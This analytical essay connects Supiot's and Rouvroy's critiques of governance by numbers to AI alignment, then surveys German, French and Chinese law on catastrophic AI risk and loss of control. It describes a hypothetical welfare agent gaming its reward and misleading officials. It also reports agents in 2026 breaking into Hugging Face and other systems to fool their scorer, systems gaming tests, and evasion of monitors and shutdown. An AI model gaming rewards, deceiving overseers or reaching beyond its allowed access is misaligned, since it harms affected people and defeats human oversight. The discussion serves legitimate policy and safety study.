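Alain Supiot, a French labour lawyer, argues that governments and companies have spent decades replacing rules with numerical targets. He calls this *governance by numbers*, and developed the idea in lectures at the Collège de France from 2012 to 2014 and in a 2015 book. In his view, calculation is replacing law and judgment, which would be dangerous even if every computer worked as its designers intended.

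### How a target displaces its purpose

*État social et mondialisation* ("The Social State and Globalisation"), Supiot's summary of his first year of lectures, begins with government by laws. Rulers and ruled obey the same public rules, which forbid some things and otherwise leave people free. Governance by numbers tries to programme that freedom. An authority sets a target, lets people choose how to reach it, and then measures the result. Supiot traces the method to "management by objectives", which the management writer Peter Drucker proposed in 1954. Drucker warned that some objectives can't be quantified and that it is irrational to chase a single one instead of using judgment. Supiot thinks managers ignored both warnings, and he finds the same method in France's budget law of 2001 and the European Union's limits on deficits.

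The French word *objectif* means both "goal" and "impartial". Supiot argues that governance by numbers merges the two meanings. Because a numerical target looks like an impartial description of reality, people treat reaching it as achieving the purpose it stood for. For example, a school that wants educated pupils counts exam passes, and its managers eventually take better education to mean more passes.

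The method also removes what Supiot calls the third party. Two people can bargain over a price because a state above them guarantees their identities, their property and the force of their contract. In *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, he compares this role to a parent settling a quarrel between children. Supiot thinks a target, an action and an evaluation leave a person alone with an indicator, though they may look like three elements too. A saleswoman who misses her target can't contest it as unfair unless there is a judge to hear her.

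In 2012 a court in Lyon banned a savings bank's system for comparing staff. The bank had set no official targets, but employees could follow each other's results live on a computer. Since the only goal was to do better than the others, no employee could tell at the end of the day whether they had worked well. Supiot saw the judgment as evidence that law can resist governance by numbers, but an appeal court overturned the judgment in 2014.

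### Profiles that leave nothing to disobey

Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal scholar at the University of Namur in Belgium who is read across the French-speaking world, describes a kind of power that works without giving people targets. She calls it *algorithmic governmentality*, adapting the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for ways of steering people's conduct. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* ("Algorithmic Government, or the Art of Not Changing the World"), Rouvroy (2016) argues that software looks for correlations in the data people leave behind and sorts those people into profiles, such as "potential fraudster" or "ideal employee". Organisations then use the profiles to make something that was only possible either certain or impossible, which Rouvroy calls pre-emption.

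Suppose a railway company wants to stop fare dodging. If the law forbids it, a passenger can understand the rule, break it anyway, and tell a judge that the ticket machine was out of order. If the station gate instead stays shut for anyone whose profile resembles a fare dodger's, the passenger has no rule to disobey and no charge to answer. The company has stopped him without treating him as someone who could reply, and he may never learn why the gate didn't open.

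Rouvroy also argues that algorithms preserve the existing state of affairs. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, hiring software trained on data about those jobs will rate men more highly, because the data show the results of past prejudice but not the prejudice itself. Her other example is an app that the city of Boston used to find potholes through residents' phones. Poorer districts had fewer smartphones and so got fewer repairs. Boston could have filled the gaps in its data by sending inspectors to the streets the app missed, but more data would not necessarily make the hiring software fair, since its data could already be complete and accurate.

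*Le régime de vérité numérique* ("The Digital Regime of Truth"; Rouvroy and Stiegler 2015), a debate between Rouvroy and the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, gives a better example. A life insurer could search online forums for people whose partners beat them, then charge those people more, on the principle that everyone should pay for their own risk. The insurer's predictions might be perfectly correct, so greater accuracy would not answer the objection.

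### A welfare office scored on closed cases

A hypothetical welfare office is meant to pay people the benefits they are legally entitled to, but its managers score staff on how many cases they close. A simple case takes half an hour and a complicated one takes three hours, and there are four simple cases for every complicated one. A caseworker who takes files in order closes 30 in a 30-hour week, 24 simple and 6 complicated. A colleague who takes only the simple ones closes 60 and scores twice as well, while people with complicated cases wait indefinitely.

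She could also take five minutes to reject a complicated claim because a document is missing. If the applicant reapplies, that counts as a new case to close. The managers see closures rise and believe the office has improved. But some caseworkers will ignore the score and spend three hours on a difficult file, or complain to their union. A rejected applicant can also go to court, where the judge will ask whether he was entitled to the money, regardless of how many cases the office closed.

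Now the managers replace the staff with an AI agent that its developers trained by rewarding it for each closed case. The agent might learn that the quickest way to close a case is to demand a certificate few people have, and then demand it from 50,000 applicants overnight. It might also split one claim into three to earn three rewards, without any wish to cheat.

Alignment researchers would call the number of closed cases a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and would look for a better one. The developers could reward only decisions that no court later overturns. But people who are very ill or can't understand the letter rarely appeal, so the agent might learn to refuse them in particular. It would be safer if experienced officials thoroughly investigated a random sample of cases and the developers rewarded the agent for reaching the same decisions. Even then, the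 agent might learn to write files that mislead the officials.

The office could also use the agent in the way Rouvroy fears. To save everyone time, it might hide the application form for a disability supplement from people who would probably be refused. If it hides the form from 50,000 people and is right about 98% of them, 1,000 people lose money they were entitled to. Since none of them was refused, they have no decision to appeal.

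France's family-benefits agency already profiles households, giving them a risk score that helps it decide whom to investigate. In 2024 a group of organisations challenged the system before the country's highest administrative court.

### One mechanism, two diagnoses

Supiot and alignment researchers agree on how a target can go wrong. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The robot claw that only appeared to grasp a ball is a simple example.

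In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect. They used one AI model's scores in place of human judgment, trained other models to imitate those scores, and then optimised a language model to score well with the imitators. The original model's scores rose at first, but with further optimisation they could fall while the imitators' scores kept rising. A useful proxy can therefore become harmful as optimisation increases, which would also explain why a score that decides someone's pay distorts their work more than one their manager checks once a year.

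But they blame different things. Alignment researchers look for the fault in the training process, which developers can improve, although some doubt that any score will be good enough for systems that understand more than the people grading them. Supiot blames institutions for governing by targets in the first place. If the welfare office's developers found a reward that captured everything the managers wanted, they would have solved the alignment problem for the managers. For Supiot, the situation might be worse, because the managers would get exactly what they wanted and no caseworkers would be left to object.

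They also differ over what counts as "what was wanted". Managers, applicants and taxpayers disagree about how generous the office should be. Parliament and the courts settle such disputes in public, whereas developers who choose a reward may settle them without anyone noticing. Some alignment writers ask whose values an AI system should follow, but defining misaligned goals only by what developers or users intended leaves out the applicants.

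Supiot's criticism of targets is less helpful to AI developers. A manager can abolish the score and trust caseworkers to apply the law, because they already understood what a welfare office is for when they took the job. Developers need some signal to train a model. They can tell it to apply the law fairly, but it learned to follow instructions partly through training that scored its answers.

### Regulate the tools or refuse them?

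Supiot has written little about AI as such. None of the French books, chapters and articles listed in Supiot (2026), *Publications*, has AI in its title. Others have taken his ideas in that direction. *La critique de la gouvernance par les nombres* ("The Critique of Governance by Numbers", 2025), an article in a French journal of legal philosophy, uses his work to examine the legal issues raised by digital technology. In a 2020 volume in his honour, the law professor Muriel Fabre-Magnan had already rejected the use of "trolley problems", puzzles about whom to sacrifice in an accident, to program driverless cars. According to mafr.fr's *Artificial Intelligence*, she objects to the puzzles in principle.

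Other legal scholars, such as Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025) in *Droit et intelligence artificielle* ("Law and Artificial Intelligence"), ask how to regulate the market for software that predicts court decisions so that the software deserves trust, which assumes that some of it could. The social scientist Félix Tréguer (2022) is more sceptical. In *Face à l'automatisation des bureaucraties d'État, l'accommodement ou le refus ?* ("Faced with the Automation of State Bureaucracies, Accommodation or Refusal?"), he draws on Supiot to argue that today's rules on transparency and audits avoid the question of whether to automate at all, and resemble the rules of the 1960s and 1970s, which proved too weak.

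Tréguer is right that publishing the welfare agent's reward would not give applicants any say in it. But it would show a union or a court that the office was rewarding the agent for closing cases, a practice they could hardly challenge without knowing about it.

### Three objections

The economist Jacky Fayolle (2016), in *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique ?* ("Towards the End of the History of Statistics?"), complains that Supiot blames governance by numbers for almost everything that has gone wrong in modern societies. Supiot applies the concept to both Soviet planning and modern management, and doesn't properly distinguish counting, surveys and statistical models. It is hard to say what evidence would refute such a broad theory.

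But the narrower claim about targets is testable. The English health service told ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in 2006 that some ambulance services had recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under the limit. Researchers could also test part of Rouvroy's theory by checking whether fewer people challenge an authority's decisions after it starts using profiles. Her larger claims about a new form of power are much harder to check.

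Supiot and Rouvroy also say too little about how arbitrary human judgment can be. In 2007 Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two other American law professors found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. These judges were supposed to be the impartial third party, and it took statistics to expose the problem. Tréguer himself recalls that Hannah Arendt, long before governments automated bureaucracy, described it as a system in which nobody can be held responsible. Numbers can also help the weaker side. Vincent-Arnaud Chappe, who studies equality at work in France, describes how unions use pay data to challenge employers.

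Supiot's best answer comes near the end of his book, where he concedes, in a passage Fayolle quotes, that worshipping the law can be as disastrous as worshipping numbers. He proposes that whenever a number has legal force, the people it affects should be able to contest both how officials produced it and how they interpret it. For the welfare office, this would mean letting applicants' representatives challenge the choice of score before the agent is trained on it. This proposal is better than his general suspicion of statistical models because it would also let applicants use statistics against an arbitrary official.

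For alignment writers, the most important objection is that neither Supiot nor Rouvroy says much about machines that act on their own. In *De la juste division du travail* ("On the Just Division of Labour"), Supiot describes computers as powerful, obedient and, in the words of the computer scientist Gérard Berry, "totally stupid". He warns there that managers will organise people's work on the model of computers, which he thinks leads to mental illness and to fraud like that under Soviet planning. Rouvroy writes that algorithms have no projects and make no choices.

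The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to fool their scorer, were neither obedient nor stupid. This is a particular problem for Supiot's theory, which holds that people game their targets because they are free and nobody can fully programme them. The agents did much the same thing, and a capable system under pressure to raise a score may do so without being free.

Supiot could reply that people at OpenAI chose the score, ran the test without their usual monitoring and gave the agents only a task and an evaluation. He has also proposed making dominant companies jointly liable for damage caused by the organisation of work they design and control. He meant networks of subcontractors, but the proposal would suit a company that sets hundreds of agents to work. Liability would give the company a reason to choose its scores more carefully, though its developers would still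 have to work out how to train an agent that doesn't exploit those scores.

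## Catastrophic risk, precaution and the state's duty to protect

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a harm that would leave nobody to compensate, so anyone who takes the worst alignment scenarios seriously needs a legal reason to act beforehand. A small chance that AI will irreversibly harm everyone is not enough by itself. A lawyer would also have to show that the law protects what AI threatens, that the threat is credible enough to count even though nobody can measure its probability, that the state is required and not just permitted to respond, and that a court could order something definite. German, French and Chinese law each support part of this argument.

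### Kalkar and the risk that citizens must accept

Article 2 of the German Basic Law guarantees the right to life and physical integrity. Such rights mainly restrain the state, but since a 1975 judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that they also give the state a *duty to protect* life and health against dangers from private parties. According to the Göttingen law professor Christian Starck, the duty applies to legislators and officials and also guides judges in civil cases. It would cover dangers from an AI company as well as those from a chemical plant, whether or not the company's system had a will.

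In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court explained how much safety people can demand. The owner of a farm less than a mile from a planned fast breeder reactor had sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A lower court doubted that parliament could settle such a serious matter in such general words. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act, partly because a rule tied to current knowledge becomes stricter as knowledge grows, whereas fixed safety values would go out of date.

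It held that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be. But the Act did not require absolute certainty, which no technology can offer. The danger that remains after science and technology have practically excluded an accident is *residual risk*, which all citizens have to accept as part of living in a technological society.

German lawyers already had a sliding scale of this kind in police law, where officials may act against a "danger". Marburger (1981) explains that danger depends on the probability and extent of the damage, so in exceptional cases a remote possibility is enough. He also calls the variety of terms produced by nuclear lawyers deplorable. *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Litigation* draws a simpler distinction, defining danger as a sufficiently proven probability of damage and risk as a possibility with some scientific basis.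 On that account, environmental law requires the state to deal with both.

The court gave no formula for the scale, and simply multiplying probability by deaths would produce strange results. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing all 8 billion people both equal one expected death. If the state had to treat these risks alike, people could force it to act against any extinction scenario they imagined, on almost no evidence.

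### The black-hole complaint

In 2008, a German woman living in Zurich went to the German courts over the new particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. She feared that it would create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, possibly within five years. Germany is a member of CERN, and she wanted the German government to press for lower collision energies until someone had refuted the warning empirically.

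Parts of a 2010 order by the German Federal Constitutional Court resemble alignment writing. According to the court, science and technology must practically exclude the possibility that research causes an event of "apocalyptic" extent. If there is a comprehensible way such an event could happen, and scientists discuss it or cannot entirely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop. These requirements apply even if the probability of the event is unknown.

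The woman still lost, because she had not explained coherently how the harm could happen. The court expected anyone giving such a warning to address the evidence against it and to rely on causes that others could check independently. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere, and that certain stars could not exist if such black holes could destroy them. Even the few scientists who shared her fear claimed only that nobody had disproved their models. The court said that the size of the feared harm could not make up for the missing explanation, since otherwise people could stop any research project by inventing a suitable catastrophe. In Kalkar, by contrast, everyone agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it.

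A chamber of three judges issued the order when it refused to hear the complaint, so the order carries less weight than Kalkar, which a full senate decided.

### Does advanced AI pass the German test?

Warnings about AI are much more credible than the warning about black holes. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), begin with surveys in which thousands of AI researchers put the probability of humanity losing control of future AI at 19%. That number is an average of opinions, so a German court would be right not to treat it as a measured failure rate. But the German test requires a comprehensible mechanism, and alignment writers offer one that researchers can test in stages. Experiments have shown models pursuing the grader's approval against their users' wishes and, with mixed results, getting round a shutdown. Critics such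 as Thorstad deny that these stages lead to catastrophe, but they have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays that counted against the black-hole warning.

Since the break-in of July 2026, AI has fallen somewhere between the two German cases. Nobody disputes that agents can leave a test and attack outside computers, just as nobody disputed the radioactivity at Kalkar. But people still disagree about whether such agents could ever do irreversible harm to everyone.

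A complainant could therefore probably show that the state has to act, but would find it harder to show that it has done too little. The court finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has taken no precautions, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of their aim. The German government could point to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes loss of control among those risks. The complainant would have to persuade judges that these measures were plainly inadequate, although the court leaves such scientific disputes to the government and parliament.

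The Kalkar decision offers a better argument, because the court said that the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. Two years after the EU finished its AI Act, hundreds of agents organised an attack on a message board, and a complainant could call that attack an unforeseen development. The German parliament would then have to reconsider the law, though it could reach the same conclusion and could not change an EU regulation alone. The judges had declined to stop the Kalkar reactor, but the government abandoned it in 1991, before it ever operated.

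Another difficulty is that most leading AI developers are outside Germany. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Climate protection* (2021) order helps here, because it extended the duty to protect to climate change, which no country can stop alone, and held that the state can also owe a duty to future generations. However, the court did not find that parliament had breached the duty to protect. The complainants won because the law postponed so many emission cuts that people would later have to give up a great deal of freedom at once. One could similarly argue that unrestricted AI development now will force drastic emergency measures later. But the judges had an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and there is no comparable budget for AI.

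Few German scholars have applied these ideas to advanced AI. The clearest attempt is Schmidt and Vöneky's *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* ("New Ways towards the Adaptive Regulation of High-Risk AI Technologies", 2021). Vöneky, an international lawyer in Freiburg, had argued in 2018 that human rights oblige states to prevent existential and catastrophic risks from research and technology. She and Schmidt, a mathematician, write that an AI that builds ever better versions of itself is improbable but could be catastrophic, and conclude that states should not ignore the possibility.

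They spend only a paragraph on this. They propose that a company pay into a guarantee fund before putting a high-risk AI product on the market, with independent experts assessing the risk. This remedy suits smaller disasters, since the fund would be of no use to anyone after human extinction. The company would also pay after development but before sale, so the rule would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

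Most German work on AI risk concerns the EU's digital legislation. Klaus (2025), in *Digitales Risiko* ("Digital Risk"), divides the subject into the risks of data, automation and autonomy. None of the book's twelve chapters is devoted to catastrophe or the duty to protect.

### France: precaution for the environment

The French constitution has included an Environment Charter since 2005. Article 5 of the charter sets out the *precautionary principle*. If something could seriously and irreversibly damage the environment, public authorities must assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage, even if scientists cannot yet say whether it will happen.

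The precautionary principle does not require proof of causation. In 2013 France's highest administrative court ruled on a proposed high-voltage power line. Some studies suggested that living close to such lines increased the risk of childhood leukaemia, but no one had shown that the lines caused it. The court considered the hypothesis plausible enough to trigger the principle, but it found the planned safeguards adequate and allowed the line.

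The word "environment" makes the principle hard to apply to AI. The principle covered leukaemia because the danger would have reached the children through their surroundings. An AI system that seized control of banks, power grids and armies could end human self-government without damaging the environment. A lawyer could argue that it would probably damage the environment too, for instance by disabling the cooling of nuclear plants, but the protection of humanity would then depend on that incidental damage.

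Article 5 also gives authorities no new powers. In 2011 the same court held that a mayor could not use it to regulate mobile phone masts, because the law had given that task to national authorities. Measures under Article 5 must also be provisional, so it would support a pause in training the largest models more easily than a permanent ban. EU law has a broader precautionary principle that also covers health, but in a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's General Court ruled that authorities may not rely on a purely hypothetical risk.

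Attempts to extend precaution to AI have remained non-binding. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a voluntary code under which robotics engineers would follow the precautionary principle. That same year, the CNIL report by Demiaux and Si Abdallah recommended "vigilance", a duty on everyone involved with an algorithm to keep questioning what it does, because a learning system may change in unexpected ways. Vigilance suits such systems better than a single risk assessment before release, but it sets no point at which anyone must stop. French politicians have been more inclined to weaken the principle than to extend it. In 2014 the Senate voted to amend the Charter to say that precaution also encourages innovation, but the amendment never became law.

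### China: punishing danger before harm

In China, much of the argument about catastrophic technology has taken place in criminal law. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in 1986 that modern industry produces dangers, such as nuclear accidents, that cross borders and that insurance cannot cover. Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University brought Beck's idea of the "risk society" into Chinese criminal law in 2007. The debate that followed produced a theory called *risk criminal law* (风险刑法), in which the law punishes people for creating a danger, before any harm occurs. Lao warned that such a law could threaten individual freedom.

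China's offence of drunk driving works this way, since a driver can commit it without hitting anyone. The legislature went further in 2021, after the scientist He Jiankui had produced the first gene-edited babies, and made it a crime in serious cases to implant edited human embryos. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that an edited child fell ill or passed on a defect. A legislature could define an offence of training dangerous AI in the same way, and the Russian scholar Lapshin's proposal to punish people for developing uncontrollable AI would be an extreme version.

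Another offence from 2021 comes close to covering the July break-in. It punishes people who switch off safety monitoring or alarms at work in breach of the rules and so create a real danger of a serious accident, even if none happens. OpenAI ran its test without its usual system for monitoring the models' reasoning. But the offence is part of industrial safety law, and a Chinese prosecutor would struggle to show that an AI test threatened the kind of major accident that happens in mines and factories.

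Chen Xingliang, who had also wanted to remove social danger from the interpretation of criminal law, argued in 2014 that supporters of risk criminal law confuse two kinds of risk. Beck was writing about technological dangers that nobody fully understands, whereas everyone knows what a drunk driver may do. This objection is even stronger for AI. Legislators can punish drunk driving before a crash happens because long experience links alcohol to crashes. They have no such experience of superintelligent AI, so they would have to guess which act creates the danger, and might imprison people for harmless research. Liu Yanhong, who later dismissed most of the debate on robot guilt, objected in 2011 that the theory of risk criminal law must not undermine the principle that criminal law is a last resort.

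These objections do not rule out offences based on experience people already have. After 2026, the legislature could reasonably make it a crime to connect agents trained in hacking to the internet without monitoring them. Such a law would still not oblige the state to prevent a catastrophe. Unlike the farm owner near Kalkar, Chinese citizens cannot ask a court to review whether the legislature has done enough.

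### Designing for an AI "Chernobyl"

In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), Weng Chunlu asks how the design of systems and institutions can prevent a "Chernobyl accident" in AI, his metaphor for an extreme disaster that modern technology brings on itself. Weng is a doctoral student in national security and law at the Party School of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee.

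Weng writes that authorities usually manage risks in two stages. They watch a danger develop and decide whether to intervene, then choose measures to suit the result they expect. He cites the legal scholar Su Yu for the view that they may intervene as soon as a developing risk shows a prospect of harm, without meeting the fixed standards that apply in normal times. Weng adds a stage before and after these two, making the sequence "agent, process, outcome, process". Regulators would first study how AI, as the source of the risk, differs from other sources. They would also keep managing risk after an accident, because damage sets off further risks, some of which fall on later generations.

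He relies on three devices to prevent the accident itself. One is the *safety threshold*, the point in a particular system's development beyond which people could no longer control it. A fixed threshold would be either too strict or soon out of date, so developers would keep adjusting it using data on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. They would have to justify each change to outside reviewers. This is sensible, but nobody can find the true threshold by experiment without crossing it. A system that recognised that it was being tested could also appear to be well below the threshold.

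Weng's worst case is that AI escapes human control and that values, science and social order then collapse. He wants designers to treat this as certain to happen rather than unlikely. Under his proposals, critical systems would have a physical cut-off, like a circuit breaker, that works independently of the software. Any model able to write code by itself would be audited monthly, and companies would pay a deposit in proportion to the greatest damage their robots could do. If one country detected an extreme risk, it could have the relevant functions of similar systems frozen worldwide.

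Weng's rule of treating the worst case as certain removes the problem of unknown probability, but it also removes any limit on how burdensome a precaution may be. If the collapse were certain, the logical response would be to ban advanced AI, which Weng doesn't propose. His rule works better as advice to engineers, who routinely design dams for floods that will probably never come. Some of his safeguards also assume that the alignment problem is already solved. He would give each system a built-in ethics module that it could not bypass, but alignment writers worry that a capable system would find a way around it.

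By *redundancy*, Weng means several different safeguards, not several copies of one. A city that runs on AI would keep a simple offline system for water and electricity, and developers would prepare at least three technically distinct fallback plans for each point of risk. If a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, adding a second monitor with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the misses to about 1%, but adding a copy of the first would leave them at 10%. This is Weng's most useful point for alignment, because developers often use one AI model to monitor another that they trained in much the same way.

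Weng says little about who would enforce any of this. He would give developers lifelong responsibility for extreme risks, whether or not they could have foreseen them. He ends by suggesting that some people should live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think, an idea he takes from the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

### A crime of building AGI

The Polish criminal lawyer Kamil Mamak, whose work Russian scholars have cited, wrote *AGI crimes* (2025) in English. Unlike most of the scholars above, he starts from the alignment writers' fear of existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Most people who want to regulate this risk assume that it needs an international solution. Mamak proposes that states also create "AGI crimes" in national law, partly because this might motivate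 and speed up other regulation.

*Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) discusses proposals for a treaty and urges lawyers who think about enforcing one to study the International Criminal Court, though it does not treat that court as a model of best practice. The United States, China and Russia have all stayed outside the court, which makes Mamak's approach attractive, because one parliament can pass a criminal law in months. But a Polish offence would do little to stop a company in California unless it employed Poles whom Poland could prosecute at home.

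A national offence would also need a precise definition, because people must be able to know in advance what is criminal. "Building AGI" is too vague. A limit on the computing power used in training would be precise, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so a dangerous model might be legal a few years later. The law could instead require a licence to train models above a certain level of capability and punish anyone who trained one without it. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the developer knowingly trained such a model without a licence, not how likely a catastrophe was or what the developer could foresee. Parliament would still have to decide that the danger justified the offence.

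### Speculation and the incidents of 2026

Some critics believe that lawyers should leave these scenarios alone. *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that existential risks deserve thought but argues that "Terminator scenarios" draw attention away from the more pressing threat of bad actors. Critics on the left more often worry about discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Both groups object that there is better evidence for present harms and that officials' time is limited. An inspector who spends a month testing a frontier model for signs of scheming cannot spend that month checking whether a welfare office's software wrongly refuses people benefits.

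In 2026, hundreds of agents attacked outside companies on their own initiative, so sceptics can no longer say, as they could before July, that this happens only in stories and artificial experiments. No bad actor ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers reported that their models had also broken into real systems. These incidents also make the choice between addressing present and future harms less stark, because monitoring agents and controlling their internet access protects a hospital from an intrusion today and might prevent something worse later.

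These incidents do not show that AI will destroy humanity. The agents were mostly trying to get a better score, people were able to stop them, and the known damage was limited. A sceptic can fairly say that existing security methods worked, though late. But German law does not require proof of the final catastrophe. Under the court's 2010 order, a tendency towards severe harm to many people's life or health, recognised in advance, is in principle enough to trigger the duty to protect. The July break-in is reasonable evidence of such a tendency if agents of the same kind could get into hospitals or power stations. For extinction, the argument still depends on the disputed claim that more capable systems would both seek power and be able to keep it.

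## Loss of control and value alignment in Chinese legal writing

The two main worries of alignment writers have close Chinese equivalents. Chinese legal and policy texts call loss of control 失控 and value alignment 价值对齐, a literal translation of the English. A third phrase, 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), is older and has no exact English counterpart. None of the three specifies who should control what. A developer might control a model, a state might control a technology, or a country might control its own supply of chips and software.

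### Secure and controllable

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and early uses of 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") were mostly about security against suppliers. If a Chinese bank runs on American servers, for example, the manufacturer could build in a backdoor, or the US government could forbid it to repair them. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that about 75% of their technology should be secure and controllable by 2019, and foreign suppliers feared that this would shut them out. Article 25 of the National Security Law of 2015 requires the state to make core network technologies, critical infrastructure and important information systems secure and controllable.

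A 2018 national standard defined an IT product as "secure and controllable" if customers keep control of their data and the product, and remain free to choose another one. Under this definition, the bank, as the customer, should have control, and any supplier, including a Chinese one, could threaten that control.

Officials later applied the phrase to AI systems themselves. In 2019 a government expert committee made it one of eight principles for AI, and asked for systems that were more transparent, explainable and reliable. The committee's ethical norms of 2021 added that people should be able to stop interacting with an AI system, or halt it, at any time. This is much closer to alignment writing, because the concern is that people keep control of a machine that might escape it. But both documents are advisory.

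The meanings can conflict. Suppose a ministry runs a model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips. No foreign government can cut off the supply, so the model is secure and controllable in the 2015 sense, even if it has learned to falsify its reports. An American model could fail the same test even if it never misbehaved.

Control can also mean that the state steers the whole industry. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), of Peking University's law school, compare the EU to a protective parent who sets strict rules in advance, and the United States to a night watchman who mostly steps in after something goes wrong. They call China and Britain "companions" that support companies and watch them closely. In the Chinese version, the government firmly directs the industry so that AI serves its economic and social goals.

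### The national framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 deals directly with AI that escapes human control. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre published it in September 2025, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It is a technical document and is not binding. By late September 2026 the committee had produced version 3.0, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

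Version 2.0 says that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. It could end up "vying with humanity for control", as *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) translates it. Much of this resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, which doesn't require self-awareness. The mention of self-awareness is closer to Liu Xianquan's strong AI, and it could mislead a regulator into waiting for signs of consciousness, even though people could see that the agents of July 2026 were dangerous without deciding whether they were conscious.

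The proposed safeguards are more practical. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report proposals for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and for systems to have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers should also test regularly whether a model could escape control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that they should be able to return to an earlier version of a model during development. The framework has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the level depends on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and on what scale.

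One-click control would not reach copies of the many models that Chinese companies let anyone download. The drafters recognise that flaws in such a model can spread to products that other companies build on it. But their main remedy is to assess those flaws better, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory writes that the framework's core aim has moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. He wants it to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control, so these aims overlap in the worst case. But the party can also lose control of an AI that humans still control, as when a dissident runs a downloaded model at home.

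### A lawyer's definition of loss of control

Li Qiang, who directs the military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control over AI. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), he proposes that a system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

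Alignment writers would call the first condition misaligned goals and only the second loss of control. Joining the two with "or" makes the concept very broad. It would include the game agent that kept collecting useless keys, although anyone could have switched that agent off.

Li also records a different use of the term. Framework 2.0 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because terrorists could get this knowledge from a chatbot. In that case the state has lost control over information, while the chatbot may be doing exactly what its user asks. Alignment writers usually call this misuse.

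To decide when someone has control, Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to determine whether a state controls an armed group. A state has *effective control* of particular acts if it ordered them directly. It has *overall control* if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. By analogy, OpenAI arguably had overall control of its agents in July, because it trained them, gave them their tools and organised the test. It did not have effective control of the attack, because nobody there ordered it. However, the tests were made to decide who is responsible for an act, and they don't establish whether anyone can stop the next one, which matters most to alignment writers.

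### What the rules require

China's binding rules have mostly served other purposes, above all controlling political content. The main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power or national security. They apply only to services offered to the public, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks, but its article on AI does not specifically require developers to keep a model under control.

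Standards are more detailed. A national safety standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the 2024 technical document that preceded it, a service had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of those it was supposed to refuse. The document also advised caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but set no pass mark for these dangers. CSET, an American research centre that translated the new standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

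Some proposals would require a person to take over from the machine. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people, which would require a human to take over a conversation if the user clearly threatened suicide. The human would control only that conversation, to protect the user, and the requirement would apply even if the chatbot had not resisted human control.

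In 2024 two groups of legal scholars drafted comprehensive AI laws. The group around Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law proposed stricter duties for "critical" AI, including systems in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain size. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require that humans can always supervise and control AI, and would create a "negative list" of risky AI that nobody could develop or offer without a licence. Because the licence would cover development, the requirement could apply before a dangerous internal test began. But according to Geopolitechs in 2025, academic debates of this kind had little influence on policy, and the government has preferred separate rules for separate technologies.

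### Whose values?

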